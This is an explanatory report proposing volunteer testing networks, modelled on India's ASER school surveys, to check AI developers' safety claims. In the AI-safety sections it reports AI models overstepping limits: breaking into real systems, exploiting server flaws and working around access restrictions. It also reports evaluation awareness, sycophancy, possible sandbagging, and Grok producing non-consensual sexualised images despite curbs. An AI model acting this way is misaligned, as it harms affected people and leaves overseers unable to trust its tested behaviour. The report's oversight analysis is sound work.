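# Independent low-cost testing networks as a check on AI developers' safety claims

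## Citizen-led school assessment and what AI developers report about themselves

A citizen-led assessment is a survey in which trained volunteers from outside the school system give a short, simple test to a representative sample of children at home. The model began in rural India in 2005 with the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), and organisations on three continents have since copied it. Parents, journalists and officials can use the results to see what children have learned without relying on the schools' own accounts.

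AI developers publish most of the evidence about how safe their own products are. Volunteers could check it with a method like that of the school surveys. Using ordinary accounts, they would put the same scripted requests to a chatbot, record the answers, and compare them with the developer's safety claims, meaning its public statements about how the system behaves or what protections it has. Whether this would work depends on details of both school assessment and AI testing.

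### How ASER works

In 2005 India had figures on schools, teachers and enrolment, but very little data on learning, and no estimate of it for the primary grades. According to ASER Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions about ASER 2024*, most people, from parents to government officials, worried about getting children into school and assumed that a child in school must be learning. The founders of the ASER survey, at the education charity Pratham, asked whether children could read a simple text and do basic arithmetic.

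Ordinary schooling could hide a child's inability to read for years. *Citizen-led Assessments* (Bhattacharjea, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) describes how Indian schools taught and examined at grade level, so when a child handed in a blank test paper, teachers assumed she had not understood the subject. They often did not notice that she could not read the questions. In the state of Karnataka, more than 95% of children aged 6 to 14 were enrolled in school, yet the 2016 survey found that 42% of fifth-graders could not read a second-grade text in Kannada, the official language of instruction.

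Volunteers test children at home because a survey run through schools would not represent all children. India has no complete list of its schools (many cheap private ones appear on no official register), so nobody can draw an unbiased sample of them. A school survey would also miss children who have dropped out, who never enrolled, or who are absent on the day. The volunteers visit households, usually on a Sunday or a holiday, and go back later for a child who is out.

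ASER volunteers test children orally and one at a time, because a child who cannot read the instructions on a written test fails everything, and the examiner learns nothing about what she can do. The test is a "floor" test, which establishes only whether a child has reached a minimum level. Everyone from 5 to 16 gets the same tasks, and the hardest reading passage is at second-grade level, so a fourteen-year-old who gets through it with some effort receives the same result as one who reads novels. ASER Centre accepts this loss of information in exchange for a test that a volunteer can give in minutes and a parent can understand by watching. Bhattacharjea and colleagues recount that Pratham had designed the tool for its own teaching teams, so that they could discuss in common terms what children could and could not do. The national survey came out of that work.

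The volunteers come from local partner organisations, including universities, colleges, charities and some government bodies. In 2024 students from government teacher-training colleges carried out the survey in about 227 districts, more than a third of the total, so the survey is less separate from the school system than "citizen-led" suggests. ASER Centre, Pratham's research unit, controls the list of villages, the test, and the training and monitoring of the volunteers, and the survey's independence depends more on that control than on who the volunteers are.

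In 2024 the ASER survey covered 605 rural districts and 17,997 villages, and a typical round tests about 700,000 children. By comparison, the Indian government's employment survey of 2011–12 covered 7,469 villages. The government now also runs a large assessment of children, which in 2024 tested about 2.3 million third, sixth and ninth graders in schools. ASER remains the only regular source on basic skills with figures comparable over two decades, but it leaves out cities. It also does not assess children with disabilities, because that takes more time and expertise than its volunteers have.

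Pakistan adopted the model in 2008, Bangladesh in 2014 and Nepal in 2016. In Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, it became a citizen-led assessment called Uwezo. Organisations from 14 countries founded the People's Action for Learning (PAL) Network in 2015 to coordinate the work, and ASER Centre's *International collaborations* puts the membership at 15 countries by 2022. The tools are used more widely than that. Bhattacharjea and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found 56 organisations using them in 33 countries. This is probably an undercount, since the tools are in the public domain and nobody has to report using them.

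### What AI developers publish

When a developer releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a document reporting its tests of that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than two hundred pages. Its topics include help with biological weapons, conversations about suicide, child safety, political bias, and whether the model deceives its users. Anthropic states in it that its own staff ran most of the evaluations.

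The company that develops a model also decides which dangers to test for, writes or selects the test questions, runs them, sets the standard for a bad answer, and writes up the result. The scoring is often automated. For the *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025, OpenAI had language models grade the answers against its own policies. Outsiders often could not repeat a test even if they wanted to and had the money. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as a predecessor in a simulation. The simulation was built on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding tool, and nobody outside the company has those tasks.

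An AI developer reporting on its own models is in much the same position as a school that writes, invigilates and marks its own leaving examination, then publishes the pass rate. The school might mark honestly, or even harshly, and system cards do contain unwelcome results. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model, when tested as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Such admissions count in the company's favour, but readers cannot tell from them what else it looked for or which results it left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from several dozen researchers for outside inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise complain that public information rarely shows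 the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. They think the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

A critic who has only a system card can dispute its reasoning but has to take its measurements as given. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's November card section by section, and in one heading accuses the company of gaslighting its readers about a risk from AI autonomy.

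Outsiders do some of the testing that goes into the cards, on terms the developer agrees to. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed to what extent Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had ten business days of access to the model through its API, the interface that lets other software use it. For other evidence, METR relied mainly on Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary for the card, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

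### The model and the product

A second difficulty is knowing whether the developer tested the model or the deployed system. The model is the trained network, defined by numbers called weights. The deployed system is the whole product people use, including the model, its standing instructions, filters, the software that routes each request, and the interface. The deployed system can behave quite differently from the model alone.

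Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair. The 5.1 card marks which of the two configurations Anthropic chose for each test. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. When Anthropic repeated the tests on claude.ai, its consumer website, the site's safety instructions to the model improved the results. The tests in which Opus 5.5 did so poorly at refusing malicious requests also ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

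In these examples the product ought to be safer than the published figure, but a product can also be less safe. At launch, OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system in which a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, and smaller versions of both took over once a user reached a usage limit. Its system card concentrated on the two main models and put the others in an appendix. Someone who had reached the limit was therefore not talking to the models with the headline results. Developers using the API chose a model directly and bypassed the router.

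This resembles the problem that led ASER to send volunteers to people's homes. A test given in school is accurate about the children present that day, but the public wants to know about all children. Similarly, a test of a bare model is accurate about that model, but not necessarily about the slightly different product that people use.

### Three kinds of outside check

The most thorough outside check is the deep-access audit, which draws on a developer's confidential information, staff and internal systems. Some questions can be answered only this way. For its Frontier Risk Report, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. Customers could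 not have discovered this. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Such audits give the public a more trustworthy judge, but most of the evidence remains hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

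Government institutes, a second kind of tester, can obtain versions of a model that the public never uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills that year with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Tests like these can show what a model might do without its safeguards, but they don't measure how well the safeguards work for a subscriber using a browser.

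That leaves people with only ordinary user access. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessment of AI already relies on public information and publicly accessible products, and they judge it "valuable but insufficient". They are right that it is insufficient, because ordinary users cannot see how a company guards its model weights or what its unreleased systems do. But they can test the deployed system directly, publish the results without anyone's permission, and make their evidence open for anyone to check.

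### The proposal, and where the comparison is weakest

From here on, a testing network means many separate organisations or volunteers who run the same probes by the same rules and pool the results. A probe is one scripted conversation or request put to a deployed system, with the recorded answer. The network would publish a failure rate alongside the developer's own statement. This rate is the share of probes in which the system does what its developer says it does not do. Extending this approach from schools to AI is this report's own proposal and does not come from the literature on either citizen-led assessment or AI auditing.

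ASER's principles apply fairly directly to AI products. Instead of visiting children at home and testing them one at a time, testers would use the consumer product through a normal account and start a fresh conversation for every probe. The floor test would become a short list of things the developer says its product will not do, simple enough that a non-specialist can recognise a failure. The case for volunteers is less obvious. ASER needs thousands of them because children live in thousands of villages, whereas one person with a script can send a chatbot thousands of requests in an afternoon. Scattered testers are useful only if the product differs from user to user. There is some reason to think it does, since routing depends on the conversation and the account, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's output quality varies by language.

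Time is a worse problem, because AI models can change much faster than a district's reading levels. ASER can survey from September to November, publish in January, and still describe the children accurately. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A network on ASER's calendar would have started testing Fable 5.1 and published two months after Fable 5.2 came out. Developers can also change a model already in service. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. It withdrew the update and also rewrote the standing instructions of the version still in service. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and the same applies to a volunteer survey.

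Schools also cannot retrain a child to recognise the examiner, whereas AI models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI lists this capacity, known as evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its own results in the GPT-6 Astra system card. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states during simulated scenarios, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures do not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic says it aims for Claude to behave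 the same whether or not it is being tested.

A network's probes would reach the model by the same route as ordinary users' conversations, so they should be harder to pick out than a laboratory's scenarios. The network would lose that advantage if it sent the same script thousands of times, word for word. Publishing the script in advance would be even riskier, because a developer could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and the model might learn little beyond the right answers to those questions. ASER's test has been public for years with much less harm, because a child who practises for it is mostly practising reading.

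## What independent retests showed about official school results

Outside testing is worth the effort only if official results can be wrong by a wide margin. Economists have directly measured this margin in Indian schools by giving children questions they had already answered in an official test, with different people supervising and marking the retest.

### The same questions, a month apart

In 2011 the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, which has about 73 million people, began testing every child in grades 1 to 8 of its government schools once a year. Nearly seven million children in about 110,000 schools take the test, called Pratibha Parv, or "Festival of Talent". Each school and pupil gets a letter grade from A to E, and those at the bottom are supposed to get extra help. Teachers supervise the test in their own schools and mark it in most grades. The federal policy think tank, NITI Aayog,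 named the programme a national best practice.

The state's official school results then improved rapidly. Between 2012 and 2016, the average school score rose from 57 to 69 out of 100, and the share of schools with a failing grade fell from 21% to 3%. ASER's volunteers found a much smaller change. The share of third-graders in the state's government schools who could read a second-grade text rose from 7% in 2012 to 10.2% in 2016.

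Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, checked the official test results of January 2017. That February, surveyors hired by the research team visited schools unannounced and gave the children a new paper that included questions from the official test. That year, for the first time, the government had told schools to record each child's answer to each question. The researchers copied these records in 283 schools and matched each child's two sets of answers. They compared only the 69 multiple-choice questions with a single correct answer, so marking required no judgement. This left 3,435 children.

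On the retest, the children got 25.1% of the mathematics questions and 37.9% of the Hindi questions right. Their official scores on the same questions were 38.9 and 33.8 percentage points higher, at about 64% and 72%. The official figure was higher for every question but one. The gap was widest for the children who had done worst the year before. In Hindi it was just over 40 points for the weakest tenth and under 15 for the strongest tenth, so the official data were least accurate for the children who most needed help.

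Only about 53% of pupils were in school on the day of the retest, whereas nearly all had taken the official test. The children who took both tests had slightly better official scores than the rest, so the true inflation was probably a little larger than the study found.

### Ruling out laziness and forgetting

A gap between two tests doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The children may not have tried as hard for a stranger as for their own teacher. They may also have crammed for the January test, which schools knew about in advance, and forgotten the material by February.

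Singh and Berg could test both explanations because the state had tightened the rules for one grade. In January 2017, eighth-graders were given different versions of the test booklet to make copying harder, and a different school marked their answers. Neither measure had any obvious effect on how hard students would try in February or how much they would remember. If low effort or forgetting explained the gap, the gap should have been about as wide in grade 8 as in the grades below.

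The gap between official and retest results was much narrower in grade 8. In mathematics it was 54 points in grade 7 and about half that in grade 8 of the same schools. In Hindi it fell from 36 points in grades 6 and 7 to about 9 in grade 8. Eighth-graders' official answers also better predicted how they would do on the retest. In grade 7, children who had officially answered a mathematics question correctly were only about 4 points more likely than other children to get it right on the retest. In grade 8 they were about 13 points more likely. The difference between grades was in the same direction in Hindi, but chance could more easily explain it.

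The state introduced both measures at once in grade 8, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. About 30 points of inflation remained in mathematics. Cheating that got past the new rules may account for part of this, and the innocent explanations may account for another part, since the comparison shows only that they cannot explain the whole gap.

With the state's permission but no warning to the schools, observers sat in on the official test in 51 classrooms across 17 schools and saw children copying in 50 of the classrooms. In 20 classrooms, the teacher left the room for part of the test. Teachers commonly gave hints or helped a child correct a wrong answer. The state had assigned an outside monitor to every school, but the monitors rarely came, and those who did mostly talked to the staff and looked at the paperwork. The researchers picked these 17 schools by hand, so 50 out of 51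 is not an estimate for the whole state, though the teachers did behave this way with an observer present.

### Why teachers inflated scores with nothing at stake

Pratibha Parv was supposed to be a diagnostic test. Children moved up a grade whatever their score until grade 9, and no teacher's pay or promotion depended on the results, so an honest low mark should not have hurt anyone.

Teachers gave the researchers a different account. One said that if staff admitted their A-grade pupils were at C level, someone from the administration would come "with a stick asking why". The local office then took credit for its schools' A grades and passed them up to the block, the district and finally the state. According to this teacher, senior officials learned the truth only when they visited a school and compared it with the online portal. Another teacher, some of whose pupils could not manage the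 test paper, described writing the answers on the board for them to copy.

Teachers have little incentive to supervise and mark tests carefully, because doing so takes effort and honest results may bring trouble, while nobody gets into trouble for inflated ones. Singh and Berg present this explanation as plausible but unproven, since it rests on interviews in a handful of schools and offices. They have stronger support for their conclusion that official data can be badly wrong even when there is no financial reward for falsifying them.

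The Indian evidence shows that a lack of formal penalties is a poor reason to trust a figure, especially when the people producing it expect an unpleasant conversation if it is low. This applies to AI because a developer might reasonably point out that no law fines it for a poor result in a system card. The evidence also shows how a false figure can reach the top of an organisation without anyone there having asked for it. It does not show that any AI company inflates its results.

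An earlier version of *Myths of Official Measurement* found little evidence that the scores changed what schools did, according to its seminar abstract. The analysis compared schools just above and just below the thresholds in the scoring system. Such schools are nearly identical, so they should have diverged afterwards if a worse result brought help or pressure.

Bad data may not have been the main reason. Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*, evaluated a separate programme in Madhya Pradesh that gave detailed ratings and improvement plans to 1,774 schools chosen at random. The ratings were informative, but neither school management nor the children's results improved. The programme had changed nobody's incentives. The government still regarded it as a success, and it spread nationally.

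### Paper tests against tablets

In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh (2020) then tested a remedy in another state, Andhra Pradesh. The government there wanted to send parents report cards on their children and on every school in the area, which would have been pointless if schools could make up the results. In February 2019 it tested fourth-graders across an entire district, in more than 2,400 schools. A random draw assigned 768 schools to paper tests and 1,694 to tablets.

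The paper tests already had the safeguards that had helped in grade 8 in Madhya Pradesh. Each booklet came in three versions, and officials marked the answers centrally. But teachers still gave the test in their own schools. For the tablet test, a local education official brought the tablets to the school and took them away afterwards. Each child saw one question at a time, which made copying harder, and teachers could not correct the answers after the test.

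Children who took the test on paper scored 28 points higher in mathematics, 26 in English and 21 in Telugu, the state's main language, than those who took it on tablets. Many of the children had never used a tablet, which was again a possible innocent explanation, so Singh's team retested children from both groups on paper, in 117 schools, with its own staff in charge. Children from the paper schools had scored 16 to 20 points higher in the official test than in the retest. Children from the tablet schools had scored 2 to 4 points lower in the official test, a difference that could be due to chance. Inexperience with tablets therefore explained at most a small part of the gap.

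Government employees ran both versions of the official test, so getting accurate results did not require outsiders. The important change was that a school's own teachers no longer had access to the answers. Singh did not try to separate the effect of the tablets from the effect of having an official present, but more frequent school inspections were not associated with less cheating.

Singh also tested a cheaper detection method that researchers had developed for Italian schools. A computer flags classes with suspiciously high and uniform results, based on each class's average score, how much the scores vary, how many questions the children left blank, and how similar their answers are. It flagged 38–43% of the classes tested on paper and 2–5% of those tested on tablets. Comparison with the retest showed that flagged schools had inflated their scores by 17 to 21 points, and the others hardly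 at all. Singh (2024) concludes in *Improving Administrative Data at Scale* that governments could use this method to monitor their tests cheaply. An organiser of volunteer testers could also use it to catch those who fill in the forms at home.

The experiment ran only once, and people may find ways around a new system once they have studied it. Singh cites earlier attempts to use technology to reduce absenteeism among Indian health workers, which collapsed soon after they began, with the tacit consent of senior officials. He advises continuing to audit random samples even after a reform appears to have worked.

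### India's national survey against ASER

Both of these studies had the official questions and could give them to the same children. Outsiders usually have less to work with. *Assessing the assessments* (Johnson and Parrado, 2021), for example, examined the government's National Achievement Survey (NAS), whose questions the government has not published. In 2017 the survey tested 2.2 million children in school, in grades 3, 5 and 8.

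Johnson and Parrado compared the official survey's state averages with those from ASER in 2018 and the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, a household survey that used ASER's reading test and had full-time trained staff. To make the three comparable, they used only reading results for rural children in or around third grade, mainly in government schools. The official survey was supposed to measure reading at third-grade level, while the other two used a second-grade text. Its scores should therefore have been lower, but in most states they were much higher.

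The official survey also ranked the states differently from ASER and the household survey. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of state averages match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. ASER and the household survey had a correlation of 0.62, even though they were about six years apart. The official survey had a correlation of 0.19 with ASER and −0.03 with the household survey. Its results were also almost unrelated to state wealth (0.05, compared with 0.41 for ASER), which is odd, since richer places usually have better readers.

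Differences in the skills tested are unlikely to explain much of the discrepancy, because even ASER's reading and mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.82 across states. Weak readers may also have stayed away from school on the day of the official test. Using parents' reports of absence, Johnson and Parrado estimated that ordinary truancy would have made little difference, though teachers might have told particular children to stay at home. Johnson and Parrado conclude that the official averages were probably too high and were a very poor guide to which states were doing better. They cannot say how the figures came to be wrong, and they have no direct evidence of cheating.

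To avoid conflicts of interest, the official survey recruited trainee teachers from government colleges to go into the schools, instead of using the schools' own staff. ASER draws on the same colleges in many districts, yet the two surveys got very different results. Choosing testers who don't work for the school is evidently not enough. It may matter more that ASER tests children orally at home and that its organiser has no schools of its own to defend.

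### ASER has errors of its own

Johnson and Parrado then examined ASER. Its agreement with another survey suggests that its averages are not badly biased, but they could still vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to children's reading. Partner organisations might train or supervise volunteers differently. The volunteers also choose households by walking round a village and stopping at regular intervals, which is cheaper than listing every household first but leaves more room for mistakes.

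To estimate this noise, Johnson and Parrado looked at whether changes in the scores lasted. Suppose a district's score in year *t* is

*y*ₜ = *α* + *v*ₜ + *ε*ₜ,

where *α* is fixed, *v*ₜ is a level of learning that drifts over time, and *ε*ₜ is a one-off disturbance. If a careless team makes the score too high one year, it will appear to rise that year and fall back the next. One-off disturbances therefore make a rise tend to follow a fall, and the other way round. Under this model, the share of the variance in yearly changes that is transitory equals −2 times the correlation between one year's change and the next. A correlation of −0.4, for example, would mean that 80% of the variance was transitory. For states, where the assumptions behind this formula fit less well, they relied on a related method that uses the correlation between scores several years apart.

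| What someone might compare | Share of variance that is transitory |
|---|---|
| State scores in one year | 5–9% |
| District scores in one year, or changes in state scores | roughly a quarter to a half |
| Changes in district scores | more than 75% |

ASER is thus a good guide to which states have better readers but a poor one to which districts have improved. Someone who used it to pick the top quarter of states for fifth-grade reading would be right about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for the top quarter by improvement.

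The method treats every short-lived change as an error, although children's reading might really improve for a year and then slip back, for example because one year group was unusually able. In that case, a jump in third-grade scores should show up in fifth grade two years later, and Johnson and Parrado found no sign of this. They also think education policies are unlikely to produce gains for only one year. However, if a partner organisation made the same mistake every year, the method would count the effect on scores as real. The true error could therefore be larger than the table shows.

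Sampling accounted for only a small part of the noise, so testing more children would not remove most of it. If the testers in a network for AI products were as uneven as ASER's partners appear to be, their results might give a reasonably accurate failure rate for a product but still not show whether the next version was safer.

### When rankings survive inflation

In Madhya Pradesh, official scores were inflated but still gave useful information about which schools were better. A school that ranked ten places higher out of a hundred on the independent test ranked, on average, about five or six places higher in the official results. These official rankings were far from perfect, but much more accurate than the official national survey's rankings of states.

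The difference may depend on how evenly schools inflate their scores. If every school adds 35 points, all the scores are wrong but the ranking stays the same. If some add 10 points and others add 60, the ranking depends largely on which schools cheated most. In Madhya Pradesh, a single government ran the same test under the same rules, and observers found some cheating in nearly every classroom they visited. Weak pupils gained more than strong ones, but this mostly narrowed the gaps between scores without reversing their order.

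The states, by contrast, carried out the national survey themselves. Averaging across thousands of schools evens out their individual quirks, but not a lax attitude shared across the state. Real differences between state averages are also smaller than those between individual schools, so smaller differences in score inflation can change the states' ranking. Neither study tests this explanation, and the comparisons differ in other ways. For example, Madhya Pradesh's schools were tested twice on the same questions, while the national survey and ASER used different tests.

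Singh and Berg give another reason why the school rankings stayed more reliable than the scores: nobody cared about them. Officials looked at the letter grades, so teachers had a reason to get their pupils over a threshold but not to outrank other schools. If the state began rewarding schools for their rank, the rankings might become as unreliable as the scores. Even without such rewards, some groups of schools may inflate scores more than others. In Andhra Pradesh, the gap between paper and tablet scores was 3 to 8 points wider in private schools than in government schools, so a league table based on the paper tests would have favoured private schools.

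AI developers are more like the Indian states than the schools of Madhya Pradesh, because each runs its own tests under its own rules. The failure rates they report may all be too low by different amounts, so ranking companies by the figures in their system cards would be risky even for a reader who already doubts the exact figures.

### Misreporting upward, and being misled from below

As in India, official statistics in many African countries look better than independent ones. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The political economy of bad data*, compared government records with household surveys across Africa. Their summary for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, covers 46 surveys in 21 countries. The official data put the growth in school enrolment about a third higher than the surveys did, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. They found no such bias outside Africa. Official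 figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries, according to Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting*.

Sandefur and Glassman trace the errors to two causes. One is that governments mislead foreign donors. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, paid countries according to how many children they reported vaccinating. A 2008 study in the *Lancet* concluded that many countries had raised their reported figures in response.

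The other cause is that the people who supply the numbers mislead governments. When a country replaces school fees with a grant per pupil, head teachers have a reason to enrol children who don't exist. The Center for Global Development has described how schools in Kenya reported rising enrolment after fees ended, while household surveys found no increase. The ministry may have believed its own figures. Madhya Pradesh looks more like this case, except that its teachers had no grant to gain.

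An outside survey can expose inaccurate school results whether schools misled the government or the government misled its donors, but the fix depends on which happened. A government misled by its schools can use the survey to find out what is going on and has every reason to welcome it, while one that has been misleading its donors already knows. Similarly, if an AI company's safety figures are wrong because its automated graders are too lenient, its managers might be grateful to hear about it from outsiders. But if the managers chose the flattering figures themselves, they will more likely dispute the outsiders' method.

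### Paid surveyors and volunteers

These studies provide strong evidence that it matters who gives and marks a test, but weaker evidence for using volunteers. The research teams in Madhya Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh hired and trained their surveyors, and the Madhya Pradesh team also marked the papers centrally. The household survey that Johnson and Parrado used to check ASER had professional staff too.

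ASER's results were close to those of that professional survey, which is the main evidence here for using volunteers. The match is encouraging because ASER's volunteers have relatively little experience and its shortcuts save a lot of money. But it supports only the averages for whole states. Finer comparisons are noisy, most likely because the quality of work varies among ASER's partners.

Johnson and Parrado therefore recommend a smaller household survey with closer supervision and a complete list of households. They calculate that a survey free of such errors could match ASER's state-level precision with between 1/16 and 1/81 of its sample. This looks too optimistic, because they also report that sampling accounts for between a quarter and a ninth of the uncertainty. If uncertainty here means variance, which is inversely proportional to sample size, the survey would need between a quarter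 and a ninth of the sample. Fewer, better-supervised testers would still be an improvement. An AI testing network has no villages to reach, so it has less reason than ASER to accept uneven work in exchange for many testers.

The audit in Madhya Pradesh also depended on official cooperation. Schools let the surveyors in, and the researchers had both the government's questions and each child's recorded answers. A network testing chatbots will often have neither the questions nor the individual answers behind a developer's published figure. Johnson and Parrado were in the same position, and had to argue that two different tests measured roughly the same thing before they could say that the official one was wrong.

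## Choosing claims that outsiders can test

A testing network can work from the wording of a safety claim even without the developer's test questions, but many claims are too vague to test. No test result can contradict "our new model is safer", because it doesn't specify what the model does, for which users, or compared with what. Before writing any probes, the network has to restate the claim so that a test could show it to be false.

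### Turning a statement into a test

A testable claim specifies a product, a version, a date, a kind of use, a behaviour and a threshold. Developers usually supply only some of these. The table below applies these criteria to two real claims. One is about the restrictions that the social network X announced in January 2026, after users had spent weeks using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of other people from their photographs. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* describes these restrictions. The other comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers an update to how ChatGPT handles users in distress.

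| | X on Grok, January 2026 | OpenAI on ChatGPT, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The Grok account that users tag in posts on X | ChatGPT with its default model |
| Version | Not stated | GPT-5 as updated on 3 October, compared with 15 August |
| Date | From mid-January | "Recent" traffic |
| Kind of use | Editing pictures of real people | Conversations that suggest psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot |
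| Behaviour | Showing people in revealing clothing | Answers that fall short of OpenAI's own guidelines |
| Threshold | None, though "prevent" suggests zero | 65–80% fewer than before |

The threshold in a claim determines what kind of evidence can test it. If a company claims to prevent something, one confirmed failure contradicts the claim, but no number of successes can prove it. A claim of 65% fewer bad answers can be true despite many failures, and checking it requires the rate of bad answers before and after the change. When a developer gives no threshold, the network has to choose one and publish it before testing starts. Otherwise, the network could look at the results and then choose a standard the product fails.

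The kind of use a claim covers matters as much. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to talk four popular chatbots into harmful answers over several messages, and 35% of their 420 attempts succeeded. That figure is useful for judging the risk from people determined to get harmful answers, but it is little guide to how often a chatbot gives one to a person who simply asks. It is also an average that includes one chatbot on which under 2% of attempts succeeded and another on which about two-thirds did. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, make the same criticism of any score reported without context. If a developer reports an 11% rate of invented facts, readers still need to know what the 11% is a percentage of, which users it applies to and under which conditions it was measured.

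Researchers have proposed standard forms for reporting AI tests. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to state which languages they tested, whether the test used images as well as text, and the exact wording of the prompts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applied its form to 101,843 published results for 5,816 models and found systematic gaps. A network will therefore often have to supply missing details itself, and it should say where it has done so, because the developer can fairly reply that it never promised that much.

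A testable claim about Grok might read: "In the first week of March, the free Grok app will return a sexualised picture for fewer than one in 100 requests that include a photograph of a clothed adult and say that the person does not consent." X never made this claim, but a volunteer could test it, and X could say in advance whether it accepted the claim as fair.

### What ordinary users can and cannot check

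Ordinary users can measure how often a product gives a bad answer to a given set of requests, and they can compare two versions if they have access to both. They can also check whether a safeguard the developer describes exists, which is often the easiest of the three. For example, OpenAI lets users report harmful content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this feature and reported the result in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. If those reports were typical, 20 is enough to show that most users don't get a reply, but the test doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI read the 19 that went unanswered.

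Some behaviour that users can see is illegal to test. Steel and colleagues took their categories of harm from a Canadian bill and covered six of the seven, leaving out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. Volunteers cannot safely test for this material, even when a developer makes serious promises about it, so a network has to leave that testing to bodies with legal authority.

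Users cannot test claims about a model's dangerous capabilities. If a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, the user learns that the product withholds help, which is useful to know, but not whether the model could have provided it. If the chatbot does answer, only a specialist can tell whether the answer would work. Users also cannot check claims about training, the security of model weights or internal use. Brundage and colleagues expect public testing to reveal less as AI advances, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers. More capable models may also deceive testers or deliberately underperform.

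Without Anthropic's transcripts, nobody can check its conclusion that it found no other security incident as serious as four that occurred during hacking exercises. In those exercises, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems, because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then scanned roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic was preparing to share some of the transcripts with METR.

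A month later, Anthropic again published bad news about its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The report describes the real-world impact as minimal, but it does not name the affected organisations, partly at their own request, so readers cannot ask them whether they agree.

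### Nine reporters and Grok

X's announcement was narrower than it sounded because it left out the separate Grok website and app. The company said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and the German broadcaster DW quotes it as saying this applied to all users, including paying ones. X also promised to block such pictures, both from the account and from the Grok tabs inside X, in places where they were illegal. A day after the announcement, Gizmodo easily got a sexualised picture of Elon Musk, X's owner, from the Grok website.

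Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States carried out a larger check, which the news agency published on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives a fuller account. The reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the pictures had not agreed, although the subjects were colleagues taking part in the test. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have fallen under American law.

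Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the picture would be used to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%).

X's statement may still have been literally true. Reuters found that the public Grok account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised pictures. Outsiders could not test the promise about places where such pictures were illegal, because X had not said which places it meant. The reporters did establish that, more often than not, the chatbot still did what many people would have thought the announcement had stopped. For most readers this matters more than whether X kept to its exact words, but a network should report the two findings separately.

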